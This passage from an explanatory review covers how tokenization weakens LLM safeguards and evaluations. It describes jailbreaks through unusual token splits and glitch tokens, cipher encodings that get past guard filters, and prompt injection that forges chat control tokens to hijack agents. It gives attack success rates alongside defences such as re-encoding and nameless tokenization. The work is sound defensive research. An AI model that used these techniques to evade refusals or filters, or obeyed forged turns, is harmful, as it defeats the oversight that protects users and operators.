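This leaves much of the defence against hidden text to the companies that build products on these models. Amazon's cloud division published a guide for them in September 2025 on defending against hidden Unicode text. Graves shared early results with Anthropic and OpenAI before publication. Graves argues that filtering at the tokenizer would be the most robust defence, because the hidden message would never reach the model.

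Products can also check documents for tampering without rewriting them. The blogger suggests asking the model whether a document contains unusual characters, or flagging documents that use far more tokens than their length would suggest. Asking the model worked every time with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Counting tokens catches only heavy tampering, since altering sixteen words in the test contract increased its token count by about 9%, which could easily pass for normal variation.

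## How does tokenization weaken refusals, filters and role markers?

Developers protect a chat model by training it to refuse harmful requests, checking its inputs and outputs with separate filters, and using control tokens to mark who is speaking. These protections all depend on token IDs, so one that works for a text in one tokenization can fail for the same text in another.

### Why refusals don't carry over to every split

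Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses an enormous amount of text. The tokenizer splits all of it canonically, but the text contains so many word fragments in so many combinations that the model learns to recognize words from unusual pieces. Refusal training comes later and uses far fewer examples, also with canonical splits. It makes refusals more probable after those token sequences, but not necessarily after others. Models trained to refuse a harmful request therefore answer some non-canonical splits of it, as Geh and colleagues found in March 2025.

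This is somewhat surprising, because post-training makes models better at answering harmless questions with unusual splits. The ability to follow instructions apparently carries over to new splits better than the tendency to refuse does.

In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) looked for the cause in the models' activations. They trained one simple classifier on the activations to detect a prompt's topic and another to detect whether the prompt calls for a refusal. Splits chosen to get around refusals made the refusal classifier less accurate, but they harmed the topic classifier no more than random splits with the same number of extra tokens did. When the researchers added the refusal signal back to the activations, the models refused again. The activations apparently still encoded the request's meaning, but the signal that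 triggers a refusal had become too weak.

### Does re-encoding solve the problem?

An attacker must control the token numbers to exploit this weakness. A hosted service that accepts only text splits that text itself, so its users can't send unusual splits. The threat mainly concerns services that accept token numbers and open-weight models that people run themselves. Someone with a model's weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, so unusual splits add little to what they can already do.

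A service that accepts token numbers can decode them into text and tokenize the text again, which restores the canonical split. Geh and colleagues consider this an incomplete solution.

Their first objection is that re-encoding loses information, because different tokens can decode to the same text. In Gemma 2, for example, tokens 330 and 235317 both decode to "q". They count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. But this hardly weakens the defence, because the model receives the canonical tokens whichever duplicate the user sent. Only users who need a particular token lose anything. The pair counts also exaggerate how many tokens are involved. A group of n tokens with the same text contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one group of 787 tokens would produce 309,291 pairs, nearly all of Llama 3's total. Such a group may consist of tokens for parts of characters, which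 often decode to the same placeholder symbol.

The second objection is that re-encoding treats only a symptom. Geh and colleagues argue that the underlying flaw is the small scale of safety training, and that fixing it might require building safety into pre-training.

There is good evidence that the problem goes beyond unusual splits. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) reports that models can understand respelled requests without recognizing them as unsafe. Re-encoding can't fix this, because the respelled text already has its canonical tokens.

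The case for changing pre-training is weaker. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned finished models from three families to treat unusually split prompts like canonical ones. This made the models more robust to harmful requests split in unusual ways and kept the refusal signal intact under attack, but somewhat reduced their benchmark accuracy. The training also had to include harmful prompts. Training on harmless prompts alone reduced the attack's success rate on OLMo 2 7B only from 40.0% to 31.5%.

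Later training can therefore repair much of this weakness, but it is less clear how well it protects against other attacks. Only one of the training methods also helped all three models against attacks that append text to a request.

### Glitch tokens and unsafe output

Glitch tokens can also lead to unsafe answers, but estimates of how often this happens differ widely. In August 2026, Tang and colleagues reported that their GlitchEdit repair lowered the average rate of unsafe output from 96.36% to 2.87%. In October, the GlitchPatch study reported that its own repair lowered the rate from 23.4% to 6.1%.

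The October study used 1,000 harmful prompts for each of three open models, with one glitch token in each prompt. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Model | No repair | GlitchProber | GlitchCleaner | GlitchEdit | GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 30.9% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 19.6% | 14.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.3% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
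| Average | 23.4% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

GlitchEdit left 2.87% of answers unsafe in its developers' test and 8.8% in this one, a gap of about 6 percentage points. The gap before repair was 73 points, so the two studies' results differ mostly in how dangerous unrepaired glitch tokens are.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of that disagreement. The October study drew its glitch tokens at random from a pool covering 12% to 20% of each vocabulary, which included tokens that counted as glitches only because the model miscounted their characters. The August study used what it calls "straightforward exploitation methods", which were designed to get unsafe answers and so should succeed more often than randomly chosen tokens. The October figure is a better guide to the effect of a typical glitch token, and the August figure to what a deliberate attacker might achieve.

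The models and the scoring may matter too. The August study reports that the problem also affects commercial systems, and the researchers notified nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In the October study, GPT-5.6 Terra judged which answers were unsafe and agreed with two human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. A stricter or looser judge would change the rates. The definition of a glitch token is a less likely cause, since both studies used the GlitchQuiz tasks.

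The October study didn't test the same requests without glitch tokens, so its 23.4% can't all be attributed to those tokens. But GlitchPatch changes neither the text nor the model's weights, so the 17.3-point drop must come from the token IDs. The remaining 6.1% could come from unrepaired tokens or from requests the models would have answered anyway.

The August study also reports that the effect of glitch tokens carries over to models with other tokenizers. This is harder to explain, because another tokenizer may split the same string into ordinary, well-trained tokens. Strange text may weaken refusals even when its tokens are well trained, or the vocabularies may share some under-trained entries.

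### When a guard model has a different tokenizer

Many companies check messages for harmful content with a separate classifier called a guard model. If it has a different tokenizer from the model it protects, the two receive different tokens for the same text. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) points out that a token in one vocabulary may become several in another, and several distinct tokens may become the same one.

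A different split is a problem if the guard hasn't learned what the pieces mean together. The guard's training data may also contain fewer unusual spellings or encodings than the larger model's. The larger model may then understand a message that the guard classifies as harmless. The Hacker News' *New TokenBreak Attack Bypasses AI Moderation with Single-Character Text Changes* (2025) reports researchers' finding that some text classifiers can miss harmful messages because of how they tokenize their input, which leaves the protected model exposed.

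Giving both models the same tokenizer would remove the difference in splits but not the difference in training. It also wouldn't help if the guard received text while the main model received token IDs from the user, because the guard's tokenizer would produce the canonical split and the main model would receive a different one.

### Counting characters per token

Some attackers encode a request, for instance with a simple cipher, so that a filter can't read it but the model can. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose to detect this with the tokenizer itself. BPE creates long tokens only for strings that are common in its training text, so it has to break encoded text into many short ones. Their filter computes

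characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags a prompt if the result is too low. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer turned 613 characters of an English speech into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. An encoded version of the same length took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92, so the filter flags only the encoded version.

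Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The filter classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the prompts correctly, with thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 depending on the tokenizer. It worked even on texts of about three tokens.

These figures are a poor guide to how many false alarms a real service would get, because about 84% of the test prompts were encoded, whereas most real users write ordinary text. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary prompts and one prompt in 10,000 was encoded, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each encoded prompt it caught.

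The filter does much worse on Chinese and Arabic. Ordinary Chinese has few characters per token because a single character can be a whole word. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore add GPT-2's tokenizer as a second check. It splits the three characters of "你好吗" ("how are you?") into six tokens. Each token produces at least one character when decoded separately, so their combined length is at least twice that of the original text. For ordinary English, the two lengths are equal. The filter can use this ratio to recognize text in other scripts and treat it differently. This reduces false alarms, but Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test whether the filter catches attacks encoded in Chinese or Arabic.

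Languages that use the Latin alphabet but are rare in the tokenizer's training text would probably still cause false alarms. Their words break into short tokens, but the second check would treat them like English. The study also didn't test program code, which often contains short symbols and unusual names. A long column of figures is especially likely to cause a false alarm, because Qwen's single-digit tokens give it close to one character per token, far below the threshold of 2.69.

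The filter can find encoded passages inside longer messages by checking a few tokens at a time instead of the whole prompt. This makes false alarms more likely, since a single phone number or product code might trigger it. A low ratio is therefore a better reason to inspect a message more closely than to block it.

### How ordinary text becomes a control token

A chat template writes each control token as a special string between the messages, and the software usually sends the combined text to the tokenizer. Before splitting and merging the text, the tokenizer replaces each special string with its reserved number, whether the string came from the template or from a message. If a message contains the string that opens a system turn, the model receives the same control token as it would for a real system turn.

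The chat-marker strings for open-weight models are public, so anyone can write them. The risk is greatest for AI agents, which read web pages and other text from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which adding the model's own chat markers raised the success rate of hidden instructions from 5.18% to 32.05%.

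Re-encoding, the defence against unusual splits, can turn ordinary tokens into a control token. This happens when the ordinary tokens spell out the control token's string and a service decodes them, then encodes the text again with default settings.

Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, examined the tokenizers of 256 popular open-weight chat models. In every one, text in a user's message could produce a control token. The usual fix is a setting that treats the special strings as ordinary text. With it on, 56.6% of the tokenizers were still vulnerable, because the setting covers only tokens that developers labelled as special. Many developers do not label the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning, which agents depend on. With the setting on, 84.7% of Qwen tokenizers were still vulnerable, compared with none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

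Zhan and colleagues found the same gap when they counted tokenizer configurations. They identified 67 distinct configurations among the 400 most downloaded chat models on the hosting site Hugging Face, and in 33 of them the setting missed markers for tool output.

### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose removing the link between text and control tokens. They copy the tokenizer and empty the table that maps special strings to reserved numbers. The control tokens stay in the vocabulary, but no text can produce them.

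The software puts placeholders in the template where the messages would go. Any special string it then finds must come from the template, so it converts that string directly to its reserved number. It sends all other text, including the messages, through the modified tokenizer.

To test this, the researchers generated 16,415 altered versions of control-token strings, for example with different capitalization, extra spaces or other Unicode forms. Without a defence, 27.3% of them still produced a control token. With the usual setting, 5.1% did, and with nameless tokenization none did. Nameless tokenization guarantees this result because its tokenizer has no table entry that could turn a string into a control token. Filters that search for the special strings also blocked every altered version in the test, but they aren't guaranteed to block others.

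Filters also damage legitimate text. A developer might paste in a chat log and ask the model to find an error in the log's markers. If a filter deletes the markers first, the model can't answer. Yang and colleagues tested this with 200 questions about blocks of text that contained the model's own markers. The table gives the average accuracy for five models.

| Defence | Copy the text | Name the first marker | Count the markers | Redact the markers | All |
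|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Delete the markers | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Replace their characters with look-alikes | 0.0% | 9.2% | 39.6% | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Nameless tokenization | 74.0% | 81.2% | 42.8% | 41.6% | 59.9% |

Models did badly even without a filter, partly because copying a marker can require them to output the control token that ends the answer. Placeholders and look-alikes did slightly better than nameless tokenization on redaction, which doesn't require the original markers. The test used artificial examples, so it shows what filters destroy but not how often real users would notice. On prompts without markers, nameless tokenization produced the same tokens as the standard method.

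### How much protection does this give?

Blocking forged control tokens doesn't stop all prompt injection, because a model may also obey text that merely looks like a new turn. Yang and colleagues placed the same instruction after different markers and measured how often models followed it. The system message described the task but didn't warn about instructions in the user's text.

| What precedes the hidden instruction | Standard tokenization | Nameless tokenization |
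|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system turn | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For forged user turns, the markers' appearance raised the success rate by about 30 points, and the actual control tokens added only 7. Forged system turns even succeeded more often on average with nameless tokenization, which leaves the marker text inside the user's turn. Some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were more likely to obey it there. The tool result covers only two models, and nearly all of its improvement came from Qwen3.8-27B.

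Nameless tokenization helped much more when the system message told the model to ignore instructions in the user's text. With this warning, Llama 3.1 8B followed 4.1% of the plain hidden instructions but 98.3% of those in a forged user turn. Nameless tokenization lowered the rate for forged turns to 50.0%. For Ministral 3 8B, it lowered that rate from 99.0% to 23.3%. The warning made little difference to gpt-oss-20b, which followed nearly every hidden instruction with or without the defence.

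Zhan and colleagues found larger effects in agents. They hid instructions in tool results and compared role markers encoded as control tokens with the same markers encoded as ordinary tokens. Ordinary encoding makes the prompt longer, so they added the same number of extra tokens elsewhere in the control-token prompts. In three of four model families, ordinary encoding lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3 8B the difference was only 8 points, because the model could recognize the forged turn from its text while reasoning. When the researchers suppressed the reasoning, the difference grew to 50 points.

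Zhan and colleagues counted how often an agent called the attacker's chosen tool, while Yang and colleagues counted how often a model printed a set phrase. In Yang's test, plain instructions already worked 62% of the time, which left less room for control tokens to raise the success rate.

Much of a control token's influence comes from its embedding, which the model learns from real turn boundaries in its training data. Zhan and colleagues found that ordinary tokens with similar embeddings can sometimes replace control tokens, so a determined attacker may still succeed without using any reserved token IDs.

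Developers can also train models to keep instructions and data apart. One such method, ASIDE, represents the two differently inside the network. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a model trained with ASIDE followed none of the instructions in forged turns, even with standard tokenization, but its accuracy on ordinary tasks was 74.7%, compared with 86.1% for a version without this training.

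## Why do developers and evaluators miss these failures?

Rumbelow and Watkins found GPT-2's glitch tokens by accident, four years after the model's vocabulary became public. Developers test their models constantly, but the usual tests are poorly suited to finding such failures.

### Averages hide rare inputs

Suppose glitch tokens make up one in every 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. A benchmark of 1,000 questions with 100 tokens each would contain one glitch token on average. If the tokens occur independently, there is a 37% chance that it contains none.

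Suppose one token in 100,000 is a glitch token. In a test of 1,000 questions, each about 100 tokens long, about one question would contain one. Even if the model got that question wrong as a result, its score would drop by only 0.1 percentage points. A model that scores 90% on one set of 1,000 questions would typically score about a point higher or lower on another, so nobody would notice the drop. Yet a service that handles a billion tokens a day would encounter glitch tokens about 10,000 times a day.

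The rate of one in 100,000 is an illustration. Li and colleagues found that more than 2% of the tokens in three real-world datasets were glitch tokens. At that rate, a benchmark question would contain about two on average. Their figure probably includes many tokens that a model misspells or miscounts but understands well enough to answer a question. Tokens that common could still lower a score slightly, but the loss would look like ordinary weakness because the benchmark has no version of the questions without glitch tokens.

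### Single tries hide inconsistency

It is also hard to tell from a typical benchmark score whether a model would give the same answer again. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to measure this. A model earns credit for a set of four close variants of a question only if all sixteen of its answers are correct. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try, but earned credit for an average of only 85.8% of the 136 sets.

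A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all sixteen attempts right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the lost credit came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time. A single test run can easily miss these intermittent failures.

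Mistakes in visual perception, which have nothing to do with tokenization, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the models would probably do better on everyday questions. The exam is relevant to tokenization mainly as evidence that a model with a high single-try score can still have frequent lapses.

### Byte fallback never reports an unknown character

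Older tokenizers replace text they can't represent with a special "unknown" token, and developers count those tokens to check whether a vocabulary suits a language. A tokenizer with byte fallback writes such text as raw bytes instead, so the count is always zero.

*Efficiency Measured in English* (Pramod, 2026) ran sentences in eleven scripts, most of them Indic, through the tokenizer of TinyLlama, a small open model that uses Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The unknown rate was 0.0% for every script, even though the vocabulary contains none of the characters of Odia, a script used in eastern India. Single bytes made up 93.6% of the tokens for Odia text, and the rest were spaces, digits and punctuation.

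Pramod describes the byte tokens as carrying no lexical content, since a single byte doesn't represent a word or even a whole character. The sequence still preserves the text, so a model could in principle learn to process it, but the sequence is very long. Each Odia character takes three bytes and the average word takes 18.1, so a tokenizer with no Odia in its vocabulary should produce about 18.1 tokens per word, and TinyLlama's produced 18.02.

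The table compares TinyLlama with MuRIL, an older model built for Indian languages with a vocabulary of 197,000 tokens. The fourth column shows how many words fit into the 2,048 tokens that TinyLlama can process at once.

| Script | Tokens per word, TinyLlama | Raw bytes, TinyLlama | Words that fit | Tokens per word, MuRIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin (English) | 1.34 | 0.0% | 1,528 | 1.23 |
| Devanagari | 6.67 | 9.6% | 307 | 1.40 |
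| Bengali | 9.59 | 40.3% | 214 | 1.45 |
| Odia | 18.02 | 93.6% | 114 | 1.59 |
| Kannada | 22.60 | 89.4% | 91 | 1.75 |

Counting tokens per word would expose TinyLlama's problem, but it can miss other failures. mBERT, an older multilingual model without byte fallback, averaged only 1.10 tokens per Odia word, the lowest of the three models. Its average was low because it replaced nearly every word with a single unknown token, which destroys the text. Pramod therefore recommends reporting tokens per word together with the share of unknown and byte tokens.

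TinyLlama is a small model from 2024, but newer tokenizers have the same gap. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of fallback bytes in public text for three recent models.

| Text | Qwen3.8 | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | MiniCPM5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 0.045% | 0.023% | 0.040% |
| Hebrew | 0.22% | 12.3% | 43.9% |
| Kannada | 1.98% | 46.0% | 38.6% |
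| Armenian | 9.84% | 81.5% | 90.7% |
| Amharic | 45.1% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Averages also hide heavy reliance on fallback bytes in individual languages. For a plausible mix of training text, the researchers estimate that fallback bytes make up only 0.21% of Qwen3.8's tokens. Counting all single-byte tokens would be even more misleading, because Qwen also uses them for digits and most punctuation. By that count, English web text (18.2%) looks more fragmented than Burmese (8.3%), even though only Burmese relies heavily on fallback.

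These byte tokens are not glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a typical fallback byte appeared about 19 million times per trillion tokens of Qwen3.8's training data. But the long byte sequences that make up Amharic words may not have appeared often.

### What does this cost speakers of other languages?

Pramod measured only tokenizers, not how well TinyLlama answers questions in Odia. The clearest harms are higher prices and slower responses, because companies charge by the token and longer sequences take longer to generate. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 19 African languages using translations of the same sentences. With GPT-5's tokenizer, Amharic took 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English, and N'Ko, a West African script, took 8.92 times as many.

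Somide estimates that a service handling a million 1,000-word queries a month, with replies of the same length, would cost about $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. Better vocabulary coverage can greatly reduce this gap, since the ratio for Amharic is only 2.47 with Google's Gemma 4 tokenizer.

It is less clear whether the extra tokens also make answers worse. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and five subjects. Tokens per word could be counted for ten of the models, and for each of these, in every subject, accuracy tended to be lower in languages with more tokens per word. This relationship remained statistically significant in 12 of the 50 combinations of model and subject after a correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each additional token per word went with a drop in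 accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

The 50 combinations all use the same languages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 50 independent results would be. Languages that are rare in training data also tend to be both tokenized poorly and learned poorly by the model, and Lundin and colleagues didn't separate these two causes.

Somide found no significant relationship between the token ratio and GPT-4o's accuracy across 15 languages (correlation 0.04). GPT-4o scored 59.3% in Amharic, despite its very high ratio, and only 37.0% in Wolof, whose ratio is 1.52. Somide attributes this to the amount of training text in each language. But Amharic was the only language with a ratio above 2.3, so the result is weak evidence about the worst-affected scripts.

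### Wrong answers look like right ones

Post-training teaches models to answer fluently even when their input is garbled, so developers and evaluators can rarely tell from the style of an answer that the model has misread something. For example, a model that took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts described the game as if it existed.

Explicit doubt isn't a dependable warning either. Kelly and colleagues had a judge model examine failed answers from their exam. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second judge put these figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. The researchers didn't check how often correct answers contained such doubts, so hedging may not indicate an error.

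Users who notice a strange answer may also blame something other than tokenization, because an invented fact caused by a misread token looks like any other invented fact. An ordinary bug report doesn't include the token IDs.

### Famous questions stop being useful tests

When a failure becomes famous, developers can fix the published example without fixing its cause. ChatGPT stopped failing on " SolidGoldMagikarp" within weeks, but later models have had other glitch tokens. Models learned to answer the "strawberry" question but still miscounted the letters in altered versions of the word.

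Testing only one version of a question can miss a failure, even when the question is new. Among the 12 best models in *Humanity's First Exam*, 61% to 85% of the four-variant sets with any failure had failures on only one variant. A tester who picked one variant at random from such a set would miss the failure three times out of four.

The exam's original questions were about as hard as their variants, as expected for questions no model had seen before. Once a question is famous, the original can become much easier for models than its variants, and testing models on it again reveals little. Kelly and colleagues therefore keep 432 of the 544 questions private.

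### Reasoning and tools cover the weakness

Companies usually publish scores from a model's best settings, but many products use faster and cheaper ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 98.3% on the mathematical and algorithmic sets of *Humanity's First Exam* fell to 57.2% at low reasoning effort. Over the whole exam, the average number of reasoning tokens per question fell from 204 to 14.

On the six string-editing sets, the average drop across 18 models was 26 points. Tokenization may explain part of it, since reasoning lets a model spell words out first. But logical deduction fell by 29.7 points, so much of the drop may come from losing the space to work through a problem. The drop also varies widely between models. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, fell only from 92.5% to 91.7% on the mathematical and algorithmic sets.

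Tools can hide a weakness in the same way. If a chat product counts letters by running code, its users see correct answers, but a developer who uses the same model without tools may not. Evaluation results therefore apply only to the settings tested.

### Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer

Developers often compare tokenizers by training a model with each one and measuring how well it predicts new text. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, that token costs −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/8 costs 3 bits. Fewer bits mean better predictions. Bits per token can't be compared between tokenizers, because they cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Researchers therefore usually divide by the number of bytes, which depends only on the text:

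bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (bits / tokens).

A model's score in bits per byte depends on its tokenizer, although many papers describe the measure as tokenizer-independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this using untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of 256 single bytes, such a model needs one token per byte and 8 bits per token, so it scores 8. If the vocabulary instead had 65,536 tokens with an average length of four bytes, the model would need a quarter of a token per byte and 16 bits per token, so it would score 4.

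BPE halves the score even though neither model has learned anything, because it has already given common strings their own tokens. On real English text, an untrained model's best score was 3.24, with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, compared with 3.93 with a vocabulary of about a million. The best vocabulary size was 504 for Hindi and about 117,000 for Russian.

Bits per byte is a poor guide to which tokenizer will produce a model that does better at particular tasks, though Schaeffer and Koyejo acknowledge that it is still a valid measure of how compactly a tokenizer and model together encode text. They compared models that Meister had trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents. Because fewer bits are better, the correlation between bits per byte and task scores would be −1 if the two matched perfectly.

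| Test | Correlation with bits per byte |
|---|---|
| English grammar (BLiMP) | +0.02 |
| Programming (MBPP) | −0.22 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | −0.28 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.30 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. Noise partly explains why they are so weak, since scores differed only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much between tokenizers as they would between repeated runs. But the grammar test had the weakest correlation even though it had the least noise.

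There is also a structural reason for the mismatch. In a multiple-choice test, let F mean that the model answers with one of the listed options, and let c be the correct one. If each option can be written in only one way, the cost of the correct answer is

−log₂ p(c) = −log₂ P(F) − log₂ P(c | F).

The first term measures how readily the model answers in the expected format, and the second how well it chooses between the options. If a model gives the four options a total probability of 1/2, and half of that goes to the correct one, the loss on the correct answer is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. If another model gives the options a total of 1/8 but divides it in the same proportions, the loss is 3 + 1 = 4 bits. Both models choose the same option, so their accuracy is identical.

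Schaeffer and Koyejo calculated the two terms for 49 released models on four multiple-choice tests. Most of the difference in bits per byte between tokenizers came from the format term, which has no effect on accuracy, although the result was uncertain for one test.

Switching to another metric doesn't fully solve the problem. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can at once give its best score only to the true probabilities, give identical predictions identical scores, and score all untrained models the same. Bits per byte averages over text, so it can easily miss rare failures. A model whose tokenizer groups digits awkwardly could still score well, because most text contains little arithmetic.

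### Closed tokenizers limit outside checks

Outsiders could catch some of the failures that developers miss, but they often lack the information they need. Somide could study the vocabularies of eleven tokenizers in detail but not those of Claude and Gemini, whose developers offer only a service that counts tokens. People who build on Claude can still find out how much more they pay for Yoruba or Amharic than for English by comparing the counts for the same sentence in both languages, although Somide argues that they can't. But a count doesn't show where the tokenizer splits a word or whether it falls back to bytes, which they would need to know to explain a failure. Lundin and colleagues left OpenAI's o1 out of their analysis of tokens per word because they couldn't get its tokenizer.

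A public vocabulary helps evaluators find these failures. For example, researchers used gpt-oss to find strings that GPT-5 couldn't repeat. But a vocabulary doesn't show which tokens were rare in training. The developers of Qwen3.8 published its weights but not the size or contents of its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how often each byte appeared in training, once from public text and once from the lengths of the model's embeddings, and the two estimates differed by a factor of about four.

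## How can these failures be tested for and traced to the tokenizer?

A wrong answer can have many causes. A model that garbles a product name may have an under-trained token for it, but it may also know little about the product. To trace the failure to the tokenizer, a tester has to change only the tokenization and see whether the failure goes away.

### Three comparisons

The most direct test changes the tokens but keeps the text the same. If a model fails on the canonical tokens and succeeds on another split of the same characters, the canonical tokens caused the failure. Tang and colleagues used this comparison to measure how far a glitch token's harmful effects extend into the text that follows. In passages containing glitch tokens, they replaced only those tokens with others that spell the same text. The swap lowered prediction loss by an average of 3.8% on the next 32 tokens, which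 were identical in both versions.

A drop in performance on a non-canonical split is weaker evidence than an improvement. The model may do worse just because the split is unfamiliar, which doesn't mean that the usual tokens cause trouble. If the model fails on both splits, the tokenizer may still be at fault, because the alternative split can be as bad as the original. The comparison also requires sending the model token IDs instead of text, so outsiders can usually run it only on open-weight models.

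Anyone with access to a model can test for a tokenizer failure by changing the characters of the input while keeping its meaning, for instance by adding a space or capitalizing a word. But such edits change more than the tokens. GPT-4o did much worse on numbers in European format than in American format, even though its tokenizer groups the digits identically in both. A good test therefore includes a control edit that looks just as odd but shouldn't help if the tokenizer is to blame. For arithmetic, Singh and Strouse's control used separators that added as many tokens as commas but grouped the digits from the left.

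The remaining option is to train several models that are identical except for their tokenizers, then compare them. This can show how much the choice of tokenizer matters across many kinds of text. It can't diagnose a finished model, and it rarely identifies which part of a tokenizer caused a difference, because real tokenizers differ in many ways at once.

### TokSuite's fourteen matched models

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models, each with a different existing tokenizer, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. Each model has about a billion weights, not counting the embeddings. The models share an architecture, training data and starting values, and tokens that appear in several vocabularies started with the same embedding in every model that has them.

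The researchers wrote easy multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, that most of the models answered correctly. Native speakers of English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi then altered the questions in ways that real users might, which produced a benchmark of almost 5,000 items. For each model, the researchers calculated

relative loss = (A − A′) / A,

where A is the accuracy on the original questions and A′ the accuracy on the altered ones. A model that falls from 90% to 72% has lost 20%. With four options per question, a model that started at 95% and ended up guessing would lose about 74%.

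The table shows the average loss over the fourteen models.

| Change | Example | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | "week" becomes "weak" | 11% | 8% |
| Different word forms | "Google is" becomes "Google's" | 24% | 4% |
| Noise | "doctor" becomes "doctro" | 15% | 21% |
| Another keyboard or script | Chinese in Latin letters | – | 31% |
| Optional accents | Vowel marks added to Farsi | – | 44% |
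| LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas | 6 becomes $6$ | 22% | – |
| Scientific notation and diagrams | Methane drawn with letters and dashes | 28% | – |
| Unicode styling | Letters in circles | 53% | – |

Only the differences between the models can be attributed to their tokenizers, because all the models had the same training data. These averages also reflect the effects of that data. Chinese in Latin letters, for example, may be hard for the models because they rarely saw any in training.

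On text with Unicode styling, thirteen of the fourteen models lost between 51% and 61%. One of the thirteen uses ByT5's tokenizer, which gives every byte its own token, so splitting text into subwords can't be the main reason for the loss. The fourteenth model, which uses the tokenizer of Meta's XGLM, lost only 11%. That tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, which turns most styled letters into ordinary ones before the model receives them. This is one of the few differences in the study that can be traced to a single feature.

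Most of the other differences are small. The average loss across all categories was 17% for TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer with 32,000 tokens, and between 22% and 27% for the other thirteen. Three training runs of the Llama model from different starting values gave average losses of 24%, 26% and 27%, so a gap of two or three points between two tokenizers could be due to chance.

The amount of training text may also matter. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but tokens vary in length, so the ByT5 model received 100 gigabytes of text and the XGLM model 477. When the researchers retrained four models on identical text, the average loss barely changed, but the differences between tokenizers shrank. Comma had originally lost 22%, compared with 26% for the other three. After retraining, it lost 24%, and the four models ranged from 23% to 25%.

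Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the design of the tokenizer affects robustness more than a model's size or training does. Size made little difference in their tests, where Llama models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights lost 26%, 26% and 22%. The evidence that training matters less is weaker. Alibaba's released Qwen3 8B base model lost only 11%, while the TokSuite model with the same tokenizer lost 26%, although both got 87% to 88% of the original questions right. The released model is larger, but it also had far more training, which probably explains much of the improvement.

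### Why having the word in the vocabulary isn't enough

A model can mishandle a word even when the word has its own token. Changing "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is" made six of the fourteen models switch to a wrong answer, although both words have their own tokens. A token gives the model an embedding for the string that the user typed, but doesn't connect that string to the word that the user meant.

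Other typing errors make the tokenizer split a common word into unfamiliar pieces. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro". Tokenizers can also split correctly spelled words in the wrong places. The Turkish word "saatteki" ("in the hour") contains "saat", the word for hour, but Gemma 2's tokenizer splits it into "sa", "atte" and "ki". It splits the misspelling "saatdeki" into the word's meaningful parts, "saat", "de" and "ki".

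Larger vocabularies didn't make the models noticeably more robust. Many of the extra tokens are copies of common words with different capitalization or spacing. TokenMonster merges these variants, and the researchers suggest this is why it had the smallest relative loss. But in one test, which replaced a country's name with its flag emoji, most of the models with emoji tokens lost less accuracy than those without.

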